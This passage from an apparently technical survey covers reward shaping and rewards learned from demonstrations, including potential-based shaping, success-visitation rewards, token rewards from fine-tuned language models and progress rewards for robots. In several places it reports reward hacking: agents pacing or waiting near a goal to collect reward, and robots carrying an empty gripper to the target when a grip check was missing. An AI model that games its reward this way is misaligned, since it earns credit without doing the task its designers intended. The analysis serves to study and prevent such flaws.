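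They present readable code as one of the main benefits because a person can check it, but this helps only if someone does. In the published reward for Hopper, the comments describe a bonus when two of the state's numbers are negative and a penalty when they are positive. But for each number x, the code computes 2 min(0, x) − 2 max(0, x), which equals −2|x|, so it penalises both signs equally. The reward still trained a good policy, but not for the reason stated in its comments.

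### Rewards that rise along the demonstration

The reshaping step requires a reward that rises along the expert's path, but it doesn't require the agent to lose that reward when it moves back. It is therefore not potential-based shaping, and the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it. The corridor rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 meet the requirement, and a short-sighted planner could follow them, but they make an agent that plans further ahead go back and forth forever.

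One of the published BabyAI rewards has a milder form of this flaw. It gives 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest target in squares. In tasks that only require reaching an object, the episode ends when the agent receives the 100. An agent standing beside the target but facing away from it receives 0.5 per step. With the training discount of 0.999, delaying the 100 by one step reduces its value by only 0.1, so the best policy is to wait beside the target until just before the time limit and then turn to face it. The success rate would not reveal the delay, because the agent still succeeds.

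The same distance would be harmless as a potential. The reward for success would stay at 100, and the agent would also receive γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = 1/(1 + d) and is zero at the end. A step from three squares away to two would then earn about 0.083, and a step back would earn about −0.084. Waiting beside the target would earn a small negative reward on every step.

*Beyond Pixels* (2026) builds its rewards for real robots in this way. From a few demonstrations, it searches for a symbolic formula and its parameters, and uses the result as part of a potential:

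Φ = φ(s) + Ψ(m)

Here m is an extra variable that the method adds to the state. Because the shaping has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on the enlarged state, a policy is optimal with the shaping only if it is optimal without it. The paper also proves that adding m does not change which behaviour is best. So a bad formula can slow the robot's learning, but it can't make waiting or circling more rewarding than finishing the task.

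## From 2025: dense rewards learned from demonstrations and past successes

A person or a simulator can often tell whether a robot has finished a task, even when nobody can write a good reward for the steps in between. Since 2025, several groups have learned rewards for those steps from recorded attempts or demonstrations. Most of these rewards speed up training, but only some come with a reason to expect that they leave the best policy unchanged.

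### Rewarding what successful episodes have in common

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, start from a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. They sort the agent's past episodes into successes and failures. Let w⁺ₕ(s,a) be the share of successes in which the agent took action a in state s at step h, and w⁻ₕ(s,a) the same share among failures. The new reward is

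rₕ(s,a) = r_out(s) + λ clip_β(log [w⁺ₕ(s,a)/w⁻ₕ(s,a)])

Here r_out is the task's own reward, λ sets the size of the bonus, and clip_β keeps the logarithm between −β and β. If no success contains a state-action pair at that step, the pair gets the lowest bonus, −λβ.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the odds of success after taking a in s, divided by the odds of success over all episodes. If 20% of all episodes succeed, but half of those that took a in s do, the ratio is 1/(1/4) = 4 and the bonus is about 1.39λ. The agent receives the bonus on every step in a promising position, whereas a potential would reward it only for reaching a better one. The 1999 theorem therefore doesn't apply, and Tsao and colleagues prove a new one.

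If moves are deterministic, any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the probability of success, whatever episodes are on record and whatever positive λ and β the designer chooses. If the agent makes a move after which it can no longer finish in time, no recorded success can contain that move at that step, or any move that follows it, because a route that worked once would work again. The agent therefore earns −λβ on that step and every later one. If it had kept the goal within reach and finished, it would have earned at least −λβ on each of those steps, plus 1 for success.

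This guarantee is weaker than the 1999 one. Potential-based shaping preserves the differences in return between all policies, while this guarantee ensures only that the best policies succeed, and the ranking of two policies that sometimes fail can change. It also doesn't cover speed, so if all the recorded successes were slow, the best policy under the new reward may be slow too.

The reward can be misleading when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one button succeeds with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, but the only two attempts so far are a success with the first and a failure with the second. In the main simulated experiments λ was 0.05 and β was 20, so the bonus could reach 1, as much as the reward for success. The bad button then appears to be worth 1.1 and the good one −0.1. More attempts with the good button would correct this, but the reward discourages them.

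The theorem also requires a separate count for each time step, but Tsao and colleagues trained one model for all steps. In the corridor, suppose a recorded success went from square 3 back to square 2 before finishing, and no failure contains those moves. If the counts ignore time, going left from 3 and right from 2 earn the full bonus every time, so an agent with λβ = 1 earns more by pacing between the two squares than by finishing. Separate counts prevent this because the detour earns the bonus only at the time steps when the recorded agent made it.

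New episodes give some protection against these loops. If an agent paces until time runs out, it adds a failure full of those moves, and their bonus turns negative. But if it paces and then finishes just in time, it adds a success, which supports rewarding the pacing. Giving the model the time step didn't improve results on average, so such loops may be rare in the robot tasks.

### Adversarial IRL with the agent's own successes

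Counting visits works only in small tasks. With camera images, the method trains a classifier f to estimate the probability that a state and action came from a success, and estimates the log ratio as log f − log(1 − f). AIRL uses the same formula, but its positive examples are a fixed set of expert demonstrations and its negative examples are everything the learner does. Tsao and colleagues add every new success to the positive examples and only failures to the negative ones. Unlike AIRL's classifier, theirs can therefore still distinguish good moves from bad ones once the learner performs well.

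Most tests of the reward started with robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. One learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves the policy's network unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. The other learns a correction to each action. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO, the starting policies succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. With the new reward, both algorithms ended above 80% on average in each kitchen. The correction method either needed at most half as many steps as its competitors or ended with a clearly higher success rate. On three tasks from another collection, it reached about 90%, while every other reward failed to improve the policy.

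The new reward produced a similar gain for π₀, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. On four tasks where π₀ began with a success rate of 10% to 30%, it reached 90% in about half the steps it needed with the task's reward alone. On a real robot arm, the new reward raised the success rate above 80% on three tasks, two of which showed no progress with the task's reward alone.

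One competing method used GAIL's classifier plus the task's reward, with the successes from 20 initial attempts as its only positive examples. On a task where the starting policy succeeds 2% of the time, 20 attempts contain no success about two times in three, so this method often had no positive examples. It also counted later successes as negative examples, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. In a separate test, Tsao and colleagues' own method learned more slowly when they mixed successes into its negative examples, which suggests that this difference matters.

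When a policy was trained from scratch with 200 human demonstrations, the paper's reward did no better than ordinary GAIL, which doesn't use success labels. The labels helped when there were few good examples at the start and the agent could produce more itself.

### Token rewards from a fine-tuned language model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to make expert answers more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a form of IRL and that the fine-tuned model contains a reward for every token.

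They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Moves are deterministic, because adding a token to a text always gives the same result, and there is no discount. They compare fine-tuning with inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that learns Q from demonstrations and derives the reward from it. If the method puts no penalty on the reward, it maximises the average over expert answers of

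Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in each term makes the values cancel along the answer, as potentials do. The remainder is Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)], which equals Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ), the quantity that fine-tuning maximises.

The algebra is correct, but fine-tuning does not fix V, so it determines the reward only up to shaping, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most a multiple of the error in the policy. Their proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the equivalence omits.

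They resolve the ambiguity by dropping V and starting from log π_SFT, the log-probabilities of the fine-tuned model. In the maximum-entropy model, the best policy for this reward is the fine-tuned model itself, so training on it would change nothing. Without the bonus for randomness, training favours short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive and each extra token lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

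r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

This reward measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed. It is not a shaped version of log π_SFT, because the subtracted term differs between tokens, so the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that the two rewards have the same optimal policy. A token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 gets a reward of 4.6, while one that rose from 0.5 to 0.9 gets 0.59. A policy that only maximised r̂ would favour tokens of the first kind, although the fine-tuned model almost never uses them. In the experiments, a low learning rate and a light penalty on drift limited how far the policy moved.

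Li and colleagues bound the harm from errors in r̂. If training raises the total of r̂ by m, the true return changes by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the length of the answer and ε is the largest error in any token's reward. For answers of 1,024 tokens, the limit in their experiments, an error of 0.01 subtracts about 20 from the guaranteed gain.

They fine-tuned four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers, then trained them further on the same prompts with r̂. GPT-4o compared each model's answers from before and after this further training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the later answers won on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. A score of 50 means no change.

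| Model | r̂ for each token | Total of r̂ at the end of the answer | V kept in the reward | No halfway copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

The first two columns use the same total reward. REINFORCE, the learning algorithm, credits each token with the reward that follows it. Giving all the reward at the end also credits each token with reward from earlier tokens, which it could not have affected. This adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of learning, so the gain in the first column comes from reduced noise. Keeping V also adds noise without changing the average direction, as expected, since fine-tuning doesn't determine V. The drop in the last column fits the bias towards short answers.

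The best competing method that used only the same demonstrations won between 56.2% and 60.3%, so the advantage over it ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 points. These verdicts measure whether the answers improved by GPT-4o's judgment, and they are not evidence that r̂ is the reward the experts were following.

### Progress as a potential

In robotics, the reward usually lacks information about how far the robot has progressed through the task. A demonstration gives a simple estimate of this, the fraction of its running time that has passed. In the corridor, the direct walk assigns 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to squares 0 to 3. Used as a potential that is zero at the goal, these fractions give a shaped reward of 0.175 to 0.25 for every move right, including the goal reward on the last one, and −0.25 to −0.3 for moving left from squares 1 to 3. But used as a direct reward for entering each square, they would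 make the agent move back and forth between squares 2 and 3, like the corridor rewards of 1 to 4.

*Beyond Pixels* uses elapsed time in the first way. GPT-4.1 proposes formulas for the potential, and a numerical search tunes their constants. Each formula's score depends partly on how steadily the potential rises over time in five demonstrations. The formulas use the tracked positions of points on the gripper, the object and the target instead of raw images, so a change of colour or camera angle should matter less.

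The method also tracks the highest potential level the robot has reached so far, which is the extra variable in its state. This is meant to solve a problem the paper calls potential collapse. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends in a low-potential state, so its total shaping reward is nearly the same as if it had never lifted the object. Tracking the highest level lets the robot keep credit for the lift.

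The credit counts towards the total only if the potential is nonzero when the episode ends. The theorem in *Beyond Pixels* covers discounted tasks without a time limit, so its guarantee is inexact if the credit is kept in a task that has a time limit. The risk is probably small here, because a successful ending should also have the highest potential.

In simulation, agents trained with this potential reached 96% success on four simple tasks and 42% on four hard ones, nearly double the best competing method's rate on the hard tasks. The real-robot tests covered three tasks, and the policy started from 5 to 20 demonstrations. After 20 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. With the strongest competing reward, a model trained on large robot datasets, it succeeded in 8 and 5 attempts, and with the sparse reward in none. By 40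 minutes, the competing reward had matched the potential on both tasks. After an hour, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts with the potential and in none with the other rewards.

The researchers then reused the box reward in four variations of the task, training a new policy for 30 minutes in each. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the box moved further away, 15 with the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 with two unfamiliar boxes. The competitor's totals were 0, 2, 0 and 0. Many studies of transferable rewards compute the best policy directly, whereas this test measures how fast a robot can learn from the transferred reward.

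The five demonstrations include no failures, which limits what a flexible model can learn from them. A neural network used in place of the formula tracked time in the demonstrations slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.99 against 0.97), but it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts (0.60 against 0.80). The potential can also discourage useful moves. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back, which lowers the potential. Pulling back is still part of the best policy, but a learner may take longer to discover it.

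### The same judgements with and without the potential form

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, need no demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, compares pairs of images from training and chooses the one closer to a goal described in words. A second network learns a score r_ψ for each image that agrees with these choices, and the potential is

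Φ(s) = 0.9 σ(r_ψ(s))

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The potential is zero at terminal states. Its maximum of 0.9 is below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal always pays. Whenever the scores change, the method recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored moves.

On seven simulated tasks, the model's choices matched the true order of the images between 48% and 75% of the time, and on two of the tasks they were no more accurate than always choosing the same position. On the four tasks that used Ovis2, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. If both orders of a pair appear in training, this bias pushes the two images' scores together, which weakens the guidance without reversing it.

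The comparison with the earlier method RL-VLM-F most directly tests the potential form. RL-VLM-F also learns scores from a vision-language model's choices but uses them as a reward, to which Müller and Kudenko added the sparse task reward. In five tasks with labels better than chance, the potential always beat the sparse reward. The direct reward did about as well as the potential in two of these tasks and interfered with learning in the other three. In the two tasks with chance-level labels, the potential was still slightly better than the sparse reward, while the direct reward could fall below it. Each result averages five training runs.

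Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the right answer and gave a wrong one at a chosen rate. On a door-opening task, agents learned faster than with random labels once at least 60% of the labels were right. With every label wrong, agents were slow at first but still learned the task, much as Devlin and Kudenko's agents had with random potentials.

### Progress added directly to the reward

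In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use progress scores directly and focus on making them accurate. They built a set of about 27,000 robot episodes, many with deliberate failures such as missed grasps, collisions and dropped objects. In the simulated failures, the score rises until the mistake and then falls. They trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the score from recent images and the instruction. Its average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the best competing model. Its error was 0.259 on recordings from real robots. When the failures were left out of training, the average error rose from 0.081 to 0.131.

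For training π₀ in simulation, they add the score r_model after every five actions:

r = r_sim + (5/T_max) r_model

where r_sim is the simulator's reward for success and T_max is the time limit. The bonuses add up to at most 1 over an episode, so an agent can't earn more by never finishing than by finishing, at least without discounting. It can still earn more by waiting near the goal and finishing late, as with GRACE's BabyAI reward. Success rates, which would not reveal such a delay, were similar to or better than those of training with the sparse reward.

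On a real robot, Fang and colleagues instead gave a reward of −1 + r_model at each step until the task was complete. Since the score r_model never exceeds 1, the robot can't earn a positive reward by waiting, so it has no reason to loop. A long route through high-scoring positions can still earn more total reward than a short one through low-scoring positions. Success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. With 10 trials for each policy, these gains are two and three extra successes, which could easily be chance.

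Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, learn from 30 expert videos per task. A vision-language model splits each video into K stages, such as reaching, grasping and placing. One network then learns to recognise the current stage k, counted from 0, and another to estimate the fraction p of that stage completed, again using elapsed time as the label. The reward on each step is

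r = (k + p)/K, or 1 on success

The reward favors finishing the task if the robot keeps receiving 1 on every step after success. If the episode ends at success, the reward has the same problem as in the bicycle example. A robot in the last of three stages with p = 0.9 earns 0.97 per step for staying where it is, so waiting for many steps earns far more than a single reward of 1 for finishing.

Yang and colleagues rely on checks rather than a theorem. If an image looks unlike the training data, the stage resets to the first. If the state is far from anything in the videos, p becomes 0. For tasks that involve picking up an object, a separate network must confirm a firm grip before the stage can advance. Without this check, the reward advanced to the next stage too early, and robots carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. The check addressed this one form of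 reward hacking, which the researchers knew about.

With the checks in place, policies trained from scratch on this reward outperformed policies trained on two other image-based rewards in all 14 simulated tasks. The table shows success rates for three of these tasks, averaged over 50 test episodes. The imitation policy learned from the same videos.

| Reward or method | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
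| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage and progress reward | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.632 |
| Dense reward written by hand | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| Sparse reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Imitation policy | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.060 |

The learned reward matched the handwritten one on every task except picking up the cube, the task that requires a grasp. On a real robot, Yang and colleagues only used the learned reward to score videos of successes and failures and did not train a policy.

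### Which of these methods are inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell's IRL has only the expert's behaviour to work from, but five of these six methods need a signal of success.

| Method | Source of the dense signal | Protection for the optimal policy | Needs a success signal | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsao and colleagues | the agent's successes and failures | theorem for deterministic moves | yes | no sign in the tests |
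| Li and colleagues | expert answers | none for r̂ | no | results fit a bias to short answers without the halfway copy |
| *Beyond Pixels* | five demonstrations | potential form, inexact at time limits | yes | no sign in the tests |
| Müller and Kudenko | a model's choices between images | potential form | yes | none with the potential; interference when used directly |
| Fang and colleagues | labelled successes and failures | limit on the total bonus in simulation | yes | success rates would miss delays |
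| Yang and colleagues | expert videos | checks on images and grip | yes | empty gripper without the grip check |

Only Li and colleagues start, as Ng and Russell did, with demonstrations and no task reward. Their first reward, log π_SFT, explains the expert in the maximum-entropy model. The reward they finally train on, r̂, improves the policy but doesn't have to make the expert's answers optimal. GRACE, which writes a reward as code from demonstrations, and EvIL, which adds a potential to a recovered reward, are closer to Ng and Russell's original question.

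Yang and colleagues learn stage rewards from expert videos without checking whether the expert's behaviour is optimal under them. Their method fits a measure of time and relies on a success signal to define the goal. *Beyond Pixels* and the method of Tsao and colleagues also take the goal as given and learn only the guidance, much as Brys and colleagues did with demonstrations in 2015. Müller and Kudenko use no expert behaviour, and Fang and colleagues fit labels that a program assigned. These methods all aim to make rewards easy to learn from, but someone who has only demonstrations would first need IRL or a person to define success.
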